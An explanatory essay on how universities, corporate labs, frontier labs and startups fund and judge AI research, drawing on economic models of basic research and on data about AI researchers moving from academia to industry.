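# Research Incentives in Universities and Companies, and the Case for Long-Horizon Work in AI

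## Who does AI research, and how each side is paid and judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study and building of computer systems that do work people normally do by thinking, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Most of it is now machine learning, in which researchers train a model on examples until its outputs are good enough to use, instead of writing out the rules of a task. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies. Universities pay professors and students who are expected to publish what they find, while companies pay researchers to produce things the company can use or sell.

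For decades, universities and companies kept to what Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes as a typical division of labour. A small number of companies have since broken it down because they have more data, computing power (compute) and skilled people, as Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023. Later work often cites their article. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, credit it with documenting industry's growing hold on both the inputs and outputs of AI research. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, cites it for the figure that about 70% of new AI PhDs went straight to companies.

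People in the field often propose that universities leave fast-moving work to companies and concentrate on problems whose benefits are many years away. Whether that is sound advice depends a good deal on how each side pays and judges its researchers.

### The balance today

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, has the newest figures. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), while universities made one on their own and five more jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI uses its judgement to pick the notable models, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. The list is therefore incomplete, and a small model that a university group trains to test an idea will seldom be on it.

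The pattern is nearly reversed for papers. Among the 2024 AI papers whose authors' employers Stanford HAI could identify, universities wrote 68.1% and companies wrote 11.5%. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and 6 in 2024. Part of the reason for the drop may be that companies now keep more of their best work unpublished, though papers that companies and universities write together are also counted separately.

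The other common measure is where new PhDs take jobs. Stanford HAI counts 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024. Of these, 288 (65%) went to companies and 145 to academic jobs. The company share had peaked at 77% in 2022, and Stanford HAI reads the fall as evidence against a "brain drain", the movement of researchers out of universities into companies. But the number joining companies rose slightly over those two years, from 280 to 288. The share fell mainly because the number taking academic jobs grew from 79 to 145.

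These counts are weak evidence for or against a brain drain. They cover only first jobs, so they miss a professor who resigns after ten years. They also come from a voluntary questionnaire, the Taulbee Survey, which on average 73% of US institutions answer, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The shift may already be over. The next edition, the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, covers degrees from the 2024-25 academic year. It reports that industry's share of all US computing PhDs, not only those in AI, dropped to 54.8% in 2024 and rose back to 61.4% in 2025, as academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%.

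### Four employers

**Universities.** The US federal government funded 55% of university research spending in fiscal 2024, according to AAU, an association of leading research universities. Universities covered 26% from their own funds, and companies covered 6%. These shares come from a survey by NCSES, the federal science statistics centre, and include every subject, so the shares for computing may differ somewhat. The median US computing department spent $10.0 million on research in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. The median for departments with 26 to 50 tenure-track professors was $10.8 million, or very roughly $200,000 to $400,000 per professor, which pays for a small group of students and not much equipment.

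Professors have what economists call creative control, the right to decide what to work on and by what method. But a professor who needs a grant has to propose something that reviewers will approve, and a student whose stipend is paid from that grant has even less choice. Houssard, drawing on earlier sociology of science, notes that universities and funding agencies still rely heavily on counts of papers and citations to judge people. Academics therefore tend to treat code as a means of publishing a paper, while company researchers treat it as a way to build their reputation and make money for the company. Houssard then compared papers and their code in four areas of AI and found that the two groups' practices differ greatly, although mixed teams lean towards the company side.

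Until 1980, patents on federally funded inventions went to the agency that had paid for the research, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year lets universities, other nonprofits and small firms keep title to such inventions if they disclose them to the agency, apply for a patent in time and give the government a free licence. The current terms are in the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*.

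Recipients declined title to about 21% of their inventions between fiscal 2020 and 2024, most often because they saw little commercial potential, according to *Technology Transfer* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the traditional route for inventions that recipients do want to own. A scientist makes a discovery, the university's technology transfer office decides whether to patent it, and a company then takes a licence or the inventors start a firm. Stanford patented PageRank, the ranking method behind Google's search engine, after graduate students there devised it. Much machine learning research bypasses this process because the researchers post the paper and the code, and anyone can use the idea.

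**Corporate labs.** A corporate lab is a research group inside an established company, such as Microsoft Research or the lab at Meta whose first director, Yann LeCun, came from New York University. The parent company funds the lab from its sales of software, advertising or other products, and it pays researchers well. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1% of publishing industry scientists earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Managers decide which areas the lab covers, but researchers' freedom within those areas varies a lot from lab to lab and from year to year.

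Corporate labs are hard to classify because they judge work by both academic and commercial standards. Their researchers publish and win prizes like academics. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins. Chesterman and Loy point out that a corporate lab conceived, carried out and paid for that work. But the executives who approve the budget also want research to bring some benefit to the business. The company owns the results under the employment contract and decides whether to publish them, patent them or keep them secret.

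**Frontier labs** are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is also a corporate lab, because "corporate lab" describes who owns a group and "frontier lab" describes what it builds. Investors, parent companies and, increasingly, customers pay for the work. Stanford HAI reports that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates and that the leading companies' spending on compute is also rising steeply. Leaders steer the research largely by deciding which experiments get computing power. They judge success by whether a new model does better than their last one and their competitors' models on standard tests and with paying users.

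OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025, about one every three weeks. Teams work in parallel, so each model took far longer than that to make, but a researcher there is never far from a release. Frontier labs share little about how they build their models. Several of the largest no longer disclose how much data they train on or how long training takes.

**Startups.** Most startups begin with a product in mind, but research-first startups raise large sums to do research before they have one. The founders choose the problem, often one they worked on at a university or a frontier lab, and venture investors fund the work in return for shares. The work succeeds if it persuades new investors to pay more for shares than earlier ones did, or persuades a larger company to buy the startup. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup from his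 academic lab and joined the company with two graduate students. The startup owns its results, and staff usually hold shares, so they have a financial reason to keep the valuable parts private.

Government laboratories and nonprofit institutes also do AI research, and together they produce about one in six papers. Their incentives mostly resemble those of universities, though they teach less and often have a narrower mission.

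### How long the money lasts

At each of these employers, someone has to show results within a set period or lose funding. The periods below are customary in the United States, and individual cases vary.

| Employer | What runs out | Usual length | What renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | A research grant | Three to five years | A new proposal, backed by papers from the old one |
| University | A PhD student's place | Five or six years | Nothing; the student leaves with a thesis, often made of published papers |
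| University | A junior professor's contract | Six or seven years, up to the tenure review | Publications, grants and letters from outside experts |
| Corporate lab | The annual budget, and the development cycle of the product the lab serves | One to three years | Executives who still think the lab is useful |
| Frontier lab | The time to the next model | Months | A better model |
| Startup | A funding round | About one and a half to two years | Progress that investors can see |

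Universities give researchers the longest deadlines, which is the obvious reason to expect patient work there. But those deadlines apply to people, and the money for a project runs out sooner. A student or junior professor who has six years and publishes nothing in the first four will probably not get the last two. Tenure removes the deadline from a professor's salary, but not from the grants that pay for the students. A profitable company has no fixed deadline and can keep a lab going for decades if its owners want to, but no rule protects the lab if they change their minds.

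### Research horizon

The research horizon is the time a researcher or funder expects to pass between starting a line of work and its payoff. The payoff is whatever they started the work to get, such as a product, a proof or an explanation. Long-horizon work is research that they expect to take roughly five years or more to reach its payoff, with a high chance of failure. A researcher and a funder can have different horizons for the same project. A student may want a thesis in three years, while the agency that pays the stipend may be hoping for a new kind of computer in fifteen.

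A project's time horizon is separate from whether the research is basic or applied, though people often confuse the two. Basic research aims at understanding for its own sake, and applied research aims at a practical use. In 2022 a team at OpenAI reported that a small neural network, trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, first memorised the sums it had seen and only much later, suddenly, began to get new ones right. Why that happens is a basic question, but it can be studied quickly. A student can train such a network on a single graphics chip, and within about a year other researchers had worked out the trigonometric method the network had learned. Self-driving cars had a practical aim from the start but took decades to develop. Teams in Pittsburgh and Munich had computers steering vans in the 1980s, when nobody could sensibly have expected to sell such a vehicle within five years, and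 Stanford HAI has only recently been able to describe autonomous vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment.

Universities also do applied research and development. In Gowder's breakdown of US university research spending for fiscal 2024, 63% went to basic research, 27% to applied research and 10% to development. The basic share was 67% in 2010.

Risk is also separate from duration, although long-horizon work as defined here includes both. A startup that spends most of a funding round on one training run takes a large risk over a few months, while compiling a dictionary-like database of a language takes many years and rarely fails outright. Arguments for patient funding are usually about work that is both slow and uncertain, because slow, safe work is fairly easy to plan and fund in instalments.

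Whether a result is made public has no fixed connection with how long anyone meant to wait for it. A company can publish a six-month project the week it finishes, or work on something for ten years and never mention it. Open science is the practice of publishing results for anyone to use, instead of patenting them or keeping them secret. Companies sometimes publish their results, as Google researchers did in 2017 with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

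Horizon also depends on what researchers expect when they start, which makes it hard to measure. Historians can measure the time between an idea's first paper and its first commercial use. That tells them about transfer, the movement of ideas, software or people from universities into commercial use, but not about what the researchers expected. Someone may solve a small problem in a few months, thinking only of the next conference, and an engineer may find a use for the solution twenty years later.

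## Why companies and universities choose different problems

Economists have two main explanations for why companies leave some research to universities. One is that a company earns little from an idea that its competitors can copy. The other is that many scientists accept lower pay to choose their own problems, and lower pay matters most when the payoff is distant and unlikely. The explanations lead to different policies. If copying were the only problem, a government could subsidise research inside companies and would not need universities for it.

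### Ideas that competitors can copy

Appropriability is how much of an idea's value its developer can capture. It is high for a manufacturing trick that a firm can keep secret and low for a law of physics, which anyone can use after reading about it.

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that firms do less basic research than would be good for society. Basic research often proves useful in many fields, but most firms work in only a few, so other people get much of the benefit. Nelson made an exception for firms that sell many kinds of product, writing that a firm with "a broad technological base" will probably find a use for the results, wherever the research leads (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, *Back to Basics*, 2019).

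Nelson's (1959) survey of the economics of invention describes how Du Pont came to develop nylon. The chemist Wallace Carothers began studying very long molecules there with no product in mind. Du Pont paid for the work because it expected to benefit from almost any advance in that area of chemistry. Someone then noticed that a rod dipped in one of the molten materials drew out a thread, so the company redirected the project towards threads and developed nylon.

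*Back to Basics* tests Nelson's idea on French firms between 2000 and 2006. As he expected, firms active in more industries spent a larger share of their research budgets on basic research. The paper then fits a model of the whole economy to the data and estimates that firms do not consider 68% of the benefits that their basic research brings to other industries. It also finds that firms do too much applied research, so the usual tax credit for all research makes the imbalance worse. The best policy in the model covers 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. The link between a firm's breadth and its basic research was observed directly in the data, but the 68% estimate depends on many assumptions about how the economy works.

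Arrow (1962) argued more generally, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, that research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. To reward the discoverer fully, the law would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every researcher who tries similar metals because of the result, and everyone who then uses those metals, which no patent office could manage. Basic research is the hardest kind to profit from, since its results are mostly useful for doing more research.

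Risk further discourages companies from funding research. A firm cannot buy insurance against failed research, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk across many small projects, acting as what Arrow called "its own insurance company", though he thought this only a partial solution.

Arrow also suggested, tentatively, that markets favour small inventions over large ones. If an invention lets firms make a $10 product for $9, the inventor can charge them a $1 royalty per unit. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $2 instead, the inventor may earn most by choosing a royalty that brings the price down to, say, $7, because more people will then buy. Customers then keep part of the gain. A monopolist has even less reason to invent, because some of the new profit would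 replace profit it already makes.

Arrow concluded that governments, or other funders that do not need to make a profit, should pay for research. These funders may still choose poorly what to fund. Arrow cited a colleague, Charles Hitch, who thought that governments avoid risky inventions. Economists have since compared grants with different terms to see how much the terms change what scientists attempt.

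In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) corrected one of his earlier arguments. He had assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding, but American patent law had come to allow patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. (The US Supreme Court ended patents on isolated natural genes in 2013.) Nelson still thought such patents harmful, because their owners can keep other researchers out. He had also grown dissatisfied with explaining universities only by what markets do badly, because the fact that companies underfund basic research does not explain why universities in particular would be a good place to do it.

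### Who decides what to work on

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, showed that universities can be the better place for early research because scientists there keep creative control over their work. Their model assumes that copying is not a problem, so a firm can own an idea however early it buys it.

In the model, a project has to pass through k stages in order. It yields a product worth V if it passes all of them and nothing otherwise. In the simplest version, one scientist works on each stage and can take either a useful approach, which succeeds with probability p, or another approach, which may be more interesting but never moves the project forward.

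Nobody knows which approach the scientist will prefer until the scientist has studied the idea. The preferred approach is the useful one with probability α. A scientist who has to work on the less attractive approach suffers a loss z, measured in money. The scientist could earn R in another profession.

A university lets the scientist choose. It can therefore hire at a wage of R, but useful work happens only with probability α. A firm always insists on the useful approach, and scientists know this when they take the job. They ask for extra pay to cover the chance, 1 − α, that they will have to work against their own preference. The extra pay comes to (1 − α)z. Let Π stand for the value of reaching the next stage, which at the last stage is just V. The expected value of doing a stage is then:

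- in a university: αpΠ − R
- in a firm: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z

The firm's advantage over the university is (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so a firm is the better place when pΠ is greater than z, and a university is better when it is less.

A firm might want to promise its scientists freedom in exchange for lower pay, but the scientists would have no reason to believe the promise. Once the owner can see which approach is profitable, the owner will insist on it, perhaps by buying only the equipment that approach needs. University administrators do not share in the profits, so they have little reason to learn enough about a project to interfere.

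An example with invented numbers shows at which stage a project moves from a university to a firm. The project has five stages, and its final product is worth $10 million. Each stage succeeds half the time if someone does the useful work (p = 0.5), and a scientist prefers the useful work 80% of the time (α = 0.8). The university wage is $100,000, and working against their preference is a $500,000 loss to the scientist. A firm has to make up for the 20% chance of that loss, so it pays $100,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $200,000. The calculation starts from the last stage, because the value of each stage depends on the value of the one after it.

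| Stage | Value of reaching the next stage (Π) | Worth in a firm | Worth in a university | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | $10m | $4.8m | $3.9m | Firm |
| 4 | $4.8m | $2.2m | $1.8m | Firm |
| 3 | $2.2m | $0.9m | $0.8m | Firm |
| 2 | $0.9m | $0.25m | $0.26m | University |
| 1 | $0.26m | −$70,000 | $4,000 | University |

At the last stage, a firm has a 50% chance of earning $10 million and pays its scientist $200,000, for an expected profit of $4.8 million. A university has only a 40% chance, because one scientist in five will work on something else, and the $100,000 it saves on pay doesn't come close to making up the difference. At stage 2, success is worth only $0.9 million, so the expected loss from a scientist working on something else is slightly less than the savings on pay. At stage 1, a firm would lose money and a university would just about break even.

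If a sixth stage is added at the beginning, the project loses about $98,000 even in a university, so a funder would need some reason besides the final product to pay for it. The model also leaves out how long each stage takes, which might be a week or a decade. The number of stages left measures how many things still have to go right, which is only part of what makes a research horizon long.

The example also shows how a university can sell an idea too soon. A firm would make an offer after stage 1, since stage 2 is worth $0.25 million to it, and a technology transfer office that wanted quick income might accept. The chance of eventual success would rise slightly, from 2% to 2.5%, because the firm keeps its scientist on the task. But the scientist's extra pay would cost more than that increase is worth. A funder who expected this sale would value stage 1 at zero and have no reason to fund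 it.

Aghion and colleagues then let each employer choose how many scientists to hire, and in this version an early sale to a firm also lowers the project's chance of success. In their example, which has eight stages and free academic labour, it is best to keep the first three stages in universities, and the project then succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm buys it after the first stage, it succeeds 4.4% of the time, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the next stage, while a university would have used many more. Free labour is an extreme assumption that widens the gap.

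### When a scientist leaves the project for another

A scientist who drops the approach that looks most useful can still produce something useful. Nelson's survey gives the example of hybrid corn. Plant breeders who wanted bigger harvests tried inbreeding corn and gave up because the inbred plants grew weak. George Harrison Shull, a geneticist, inbred corn anyway because he needed pure strains for experiments on heredity. When he crossed them, the offspring were vigorous and uniform. Inbreeding followed by crossing eventually improved the crop, though the breeders had good practical reasons to abandon inbreeding.

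In the "branching" version of the model, a scientist who leaves the main project has some chance of starting entirely new ones, so a university should hold on to the project for longer. The firm is now better only once pΠ is greater than z plus the expected value of the new projects the scientist might have started, rather than z alone.

The firm won't start new projects itself. Suppose a firm owns the idea in the example and one of its scientists sees a second project in it, also five stages long and also worth $10 million at the end. If all the work were done at the firm's wages, the first stage would lose $75,000. The firm therefore keeps everyone on its existing project, even if the new one would be worth doing in a university. It could sell the new idea back to a university, but Aghion and colleagues assume that it would get far less than the full price, because universities would struggle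 to judge the idea and each would prefer that another pay for it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2005), uses the biotechnology company Myriad as an illustration. Myriad held patents on two breast cancer genes. If early work costs a company more than it costs a university, the company will concentrate on uses close to sale, such as diagnostic tests, even though an economist might expect it to pursue every profitable use of the genes or license them to someone who would. The paper doesn't measure what Myriad neglected.

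The 2005 version adds another reason for early freedom. Sometimes only the scientist at the bench can tell which of two approaches is working. A manager without that knowledge will order everyone to follow whichever approach looked better beforehand, and nobody finds out whether the other one was actually better. Letting people try both has a drawback early on, but it gives later managers better information.

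### Evidence from job offers and laboratory mice

The model depends on scientists accepting less money for more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested this with the job offers that biologists received after their postdoctoral training. Stern compared several offers to the same person, because stronger candidates tend to get both more money and more freedom. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered less money, and this held among companies as well as between companies and universities. The pattern disappeared when Stern did not adjust for differences between people. Aghion and colleagues put the gap at roughly 20 to 30% of salary.

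The extra pay in Stern's range is in many cases smaller than the model requires. The model's equations imply that some stage is both worth doing and better done in a university only if the firm's extra pay, as a fraction of the university wage, exceeds (1 − α)/α. If scientists prefer the useful approach 80% of the time (α = 0.8), the extra pay must exceed 25%, and Stern's range falls on both sides of that. If they prefer it half the time, the extra pay must exceed 100%. It was 100% in the worked example. If z is $100,000 instead, the extra pay is 20% and the firm is the better place for all five stages.

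Aghion and colleagues recognized that the pay gap was modest and gave reasons why it might understate the advantage of universities. Stern could study only people willing to consider both kinds of job, which left out anyone who would refuse to work for a company at any salary. Firms also have to pay the supervisors who direct the research, which the basic model ignores. And if early research can branch, society also loses the projects that firms never start because of the higher pay. These points are reasonable, but Aghion and colleagues don't quantify any of them. The evidence also concerns biologists, whose choices between publishing and pay may not resemble those of computer scientists.

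*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) examines how scientists used two new ways of altering mouse genes. "Knock-out" mice, first developed at the University of Utah, have a chosen gene turned off. "Cre-lox" mice, developed at Du Pont, let researchers switch genes on in particular types of cell. Both were useful for basic biology and for finding drugs, so companies and universities had the same opportunity at about the same time.

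Universities, government laboratories and nonprofits published steadily for years, with research on knock-out mice alone leading to more than 10,000 papers a year, while companies published almost nothing. Company patents rose quickly and then fell, while patents from the other institutions rose and fell more gradually. The study interprets this as companies rushing to do projects that were one step from a product while academics opened new lines of research. Part of the fall may be an artefact of the data, which cover patents granted by December 2009, arranged by year of application, so some later applications were probably still waiting for a decision. That delay would affect both groups, however, and company patents still fell faster.

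The second test is more persuasive. Du Pont at first strictly limited academic use of Cre-lox mice, then agreed with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 to relax the limits. Nobody enforced the knock-out patent against academics, so knock-out research shows roughly what would have happened without the agreement. After the agreement, the yearly level of public research using Cre-lox mice rose 47% relative to knock-out research. The increase came from papers with keywords that had not appeared in earlier work on the same mice, a rough sign that researchers were applying the method to new subjects.

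The comparison rests on two technologies and only 28 original papers on Cre-lox mice. It also measures the effect of making a tool easier to get, and Arrow's account would have predicted that effect too. The spread into new subjects fits creative control better, but the study cannot separate the two explanations very well.

### Slow trials and neglected alternatives

A company may avoid slow projects even when it owns the ideas and directs its scientists. Budish, Roin and Williams showed this for cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Companies normally apply for a patent before they test a drug in patients, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. To show that a drug extends life, a company has to wait until it can see a difference in survival, which takes longer in patients who are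 expected to live longer. One 2011 trial in advanced prostate cancer followed patients for about a year, while another 2011 trial, in prostate cancer that had not spread, followed them for about nine years.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" found far fewer trials for the cancers and stages where patients live longer, and the pattern was stronger in company-funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Patients with little time left need new drugs more urgently, which might explain some of this, but blood cancers help to rule that out. Regulators often approve blood cancer drugs based on early signs, such as the disappearance of cancer cells, instead of waiting for survival data, and the shortage of trials for longer-lived patients mostly goes away. The paper estimated that the delay in other cancers led to the loss of about 890,000 years of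 life among Americans diagnosed in a single year. Companies may avoid long trials because the trials use up patent time or because companies want returns sooner, and longer patents would address only the first cause.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a related conclusion in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, a theoretical paper from the early 2010s. In his model, researchers can improve a product that people buy now or an alternative that people will want at some unknown time in the future. Improving the current product earns money straight away. A researcher who improves the alternative has to wait for demand to change, and by then someone else will probably have built a better version and taken the market. Society still gains from the earlier work, because the better version builds on it, but the first researcher earns nothing. As a result, too many people work on current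 products and too few on alternatives.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have researchers with different interests and beliefs, some of whom will work on the alternative regardless of the money. Creative control lets them do so. Arrow argued similarly that because nobody knows at the start which line of research is best, it is better to try many and drop the weak ones later. Nelson gave the example of the atomic bomb, for which government officials funded several ways of separating uranium. The one that produced material for the first bombs had looked relatively unpromising early on. Since officials chose these projects, the example also shows that variety in research doesn't have to come from scientists' own preferences.

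### How well this fits AI

AI companies pay their top scientists far more than universities do because they are bidding against each other for the few people who know how to train large models. They would have to pay a lot even if they let everyone choose their own work, so the pay gap shouldn't be read as compensation for lost freedom. The model treats such compensation as the only reason to pay extra because it assumes an unlimited supply of scientists.

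Companies' high pay should keep them out of early research, but the very large payoffs they expect can outweigh it. If the final value in the worked example rises from $10 million to $1 billion and nothing else changes, the firm becomes the better place for the last ten stages instead of the last three. One would therefore expect companies that think a general-purpose AI system could be worth a fortune to take on earlier-stage research, and this may be why investors will fund research-first startups.

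Companies also have far more compute than universities. The model leaves this out, because it assumes that a scientist who does the useful work is equally likely to succeed in either setting. Suppose that without a company's computers, a university scientist succeeds a quarter of the time instead of half. In the $10 million example, stage 2 then moves to the company, and stage 1 is no longer worth doing anywhere, because the university's chance of success is too low and the company's wages are still too high. Concentrating compute in companies could therefore end some early research altogether, though only research that needs a lot of compute, and much research doesn't.

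Many AI researchers also want to do what companies want done. Someone who mainly wants to train the largest possible model gives up no freedom by joining a company that does so. In the model, this corresponds to α close to 1, where firms and universities are otherwise equally good, so the difference in computing power determines which is better. University freedom is worth a pay cut only to people whose questions no company would pay for.

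Corporate labs in several industries gave scientists a good deal of choice over their research for long periods. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. They explain this freedom by the cost to a manager of learning enough about a project to direct it. The benefit of directing a project is small when its payoff is far off and large when it is near. In their worked example, the benefit is about $90,000 at stage 2 and $1 million at stage 5. So a company can sensibly leave its researchers alone for years and then start giving orders when their work begins to look like a product. Researchers who joined for the freedom may feel misled, even if no one planned to break a promise.

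Copying is a problem in AI too. Once Google had published the transformer, its competitors built their products on it. Google could use the design in both search and translation, which fits Nelson's point about broad firms, but it could not keep the rest of the value. Frontier labs have since become more secretive, although researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Secrecy gives a company more reason to do early work because the company keeps more of the value, but it also stops everyone else from building on the results.

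The worked example can combine the two explanations. Suppose an idea, such as a better way to check whether a model's answers are true, would be worth $1 billion to everyone combined, and the company that developed it could capture 1% of that. The project would be worth $10 million to the company, which would fund at most the last four stages. If the full $1 billion is counted, the research is worth starting eleven stages from the end.

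## Who leaves universities, and for what kind of company

Payroll records cover people who leave a university later in their careers, whom surveys of new PhDs' first jobs miss. The US Census Bureau holds payroll records for more than 95% of private-sector jobs, and Akcigit and colleagues used them to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

### Departures in the payroll records

Payroll records don't show who is a scientist, so the researchers started from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers listing each author's name and employer. They searched government files for people with that name living within 50 miles of the employer. This often produced several candidates, so they kept the one who had drawn a salary from that employer within two years of the paper's publication. The method identified 63% of author entries, and at least one author on 81% of papers. It works worst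 for authors who publish under initials or live far from the employer they list.

The study counts people as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or a related subject, such as computer vision or data science. It defines "industry" as any employer other than a university, college or training school, so hospitals and nonprofit institutes count too.

On these definitions, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The number in universities also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

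The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. For 12,000 researchers across the United States, the later rate means very roughly 400 departures a year. Most of those who left were young. Over that period, the rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for researchers under 40, and from 0.8% to 1.1% for those aged 40 and over.

Many of the younger leavers were probably never professors. People enter the data with their first paper, and PhD students who earn a wage for teaching or research are on the university's payroll. If one of them graduates and joins Google, that counts as leaving academia. The study gives no separate rate for professors, but the rate for established ones is probably closer to the 1.1% than to the 3.4%.

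Pay diverged most at the top. Between 2001 and 2021, pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for industry researchers and from $301,000 to $392,000 for academics, in 2015 dollars. That million-dollar gap applies to only a few hundred people. At the 90th percentile, industry researchers earned about $517,000 in 2021 and academics about $186,000. The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and any rise in the value of researchers' shares, so they understate what some researchers made.

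More ordinary movers gained less. Three years after moving, AI researchers who had gone to industry earned 63% more than those who had moved to another university, after adjusting for earlier earnings. Among scientists of all kinds the difference was 23%, about the same share of pay that Stern's biologists gave up for the freedom to choose their own research. The much larger premium in AI is further evidence that AI companies pay mostly for scarce skills.

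### Large, old firms and everyone else

People often blame startups for emptying university departments. In the best-known case, in 2015, Uber, then about six years old, hired some 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center, including its director, to build self-driving cars. Uber had announced a research partnership with the university months before. Most of those hired were engineers and staff researchers working on contracts, not tenured professors, but the centre lost a large part of its staff at once.

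The Census data show a different pattern in the years that followed. Akcigit and colleagues separate incumbents, meaning firms more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees, from all other firms. In 2017, about 2.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to incumbents, and the same share moved to other firms. By 2021, the rate for incumbents had risen to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms was still 2.6%. Incumbents therefore accounted for practically all of the increase in young researchers' departures, though other firms still hired about four in ten of those who left.

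Akcigit and colleagues connect the change to the publication of the transformer in 2017. Transformers get better with more data and computing power, and large technology firms had plenty of both. That is a plausible reason for young researchers to prefer those firms, but the only evidence for it here is the timing.

The age cutoff between the two groups also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the data, although it had tens of thousands of employees by the end. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. Unless the study fixed each firm's category in advance, moves to Google would have switched from "other firms" to "incumbents" just as the incumbent rate began to climb. Some of the rise would then be due to Google's reclassification. The remaining younger firms would also have been hiring more than the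 flat 2.6% suggests, because they would have made up for the loss of Google from their group.

The study's data also stop in 2021. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither counts as an incumbent under this definition, and neither will for years. Their recruiting since 2021 would therefore raise the rate of departures to non-incumbents. The study is good evidence that startups did not cause the rise in departures between 2017 and 2021, but it cannot show which firms are causing it now.

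### What an accepted paper does to a career

Companies could be hiring people who were going to leave universities anyway, or competing for the people universities most want to keep. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied this using records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. In computer science, a paper at a top conference counts as much as a journal article does in other fields. ICLR makes every submission public, including rejected ones, and also releases the reviewers' scores.

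Reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, where a 6 means just good enough to accept. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers averaging above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, the decision depended a good deal on which editor had the paper. Organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested this kind of luck in 2014 by having some papers judged twice. The second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

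Miserocchi and colleagues took about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and traced their jobs through online professional profiles. Accepted authors had written better papers and were more likely to have already worked at a big technology company than rejected ones. The researchers therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups matched on average in their papers' lowest and most common scores, number of co-authors, age, gender, education, and earlier papers and jobs. They measured how many in each group went to work at six large firms: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, leaving out anyone who was at one of the six in the year before the conference.

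Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of working at one of these firms by 2.9 percentage points after one year, 4.5 after two and 6.7 after three. These are large effects, since only about 4% of rejected authors made such a move. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for people who already had other academic jobs. Even after matching, reviewers scored the accepted papers 0.38 points higher on average, so slightly better work may explain a little of the difference.

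An editor's decision to accept a paper does not change the author's ability, so most of the effect presumably comes from what employers can see. Large companies, like university hiring committees, treat acceptance as a mark of quality, which helps them find people early. Some recruiting also happens at the conference. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of joining one of ICLR's smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point, but had no such effect for companies that sponsored only the year before or after.

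A smaller share of new computer science PhDs went into academia over the same years. Three years after finishing, about 5% of 2005 graduates were at one of the six firms and 26% were in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For 2020 graduates, the shares were 11% and 15%. Graduates of the 50 strongest departments shifted at least as much as the rest, so the trend does not come from weaker students failing to get academic jobs.

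The ICLR result differs by gender. For male students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of being at a large firm by 9.4 percentage points after three years and did not change the chance of a tenure-track job. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by 4 points in the year of the conference and by 7 points over the next two years. Its effect on their chance of working at a large firm was briefly positive, then fell back to around zero. The comparison includes only 728 women, against 2,354 men, so the estimates for women are rough.

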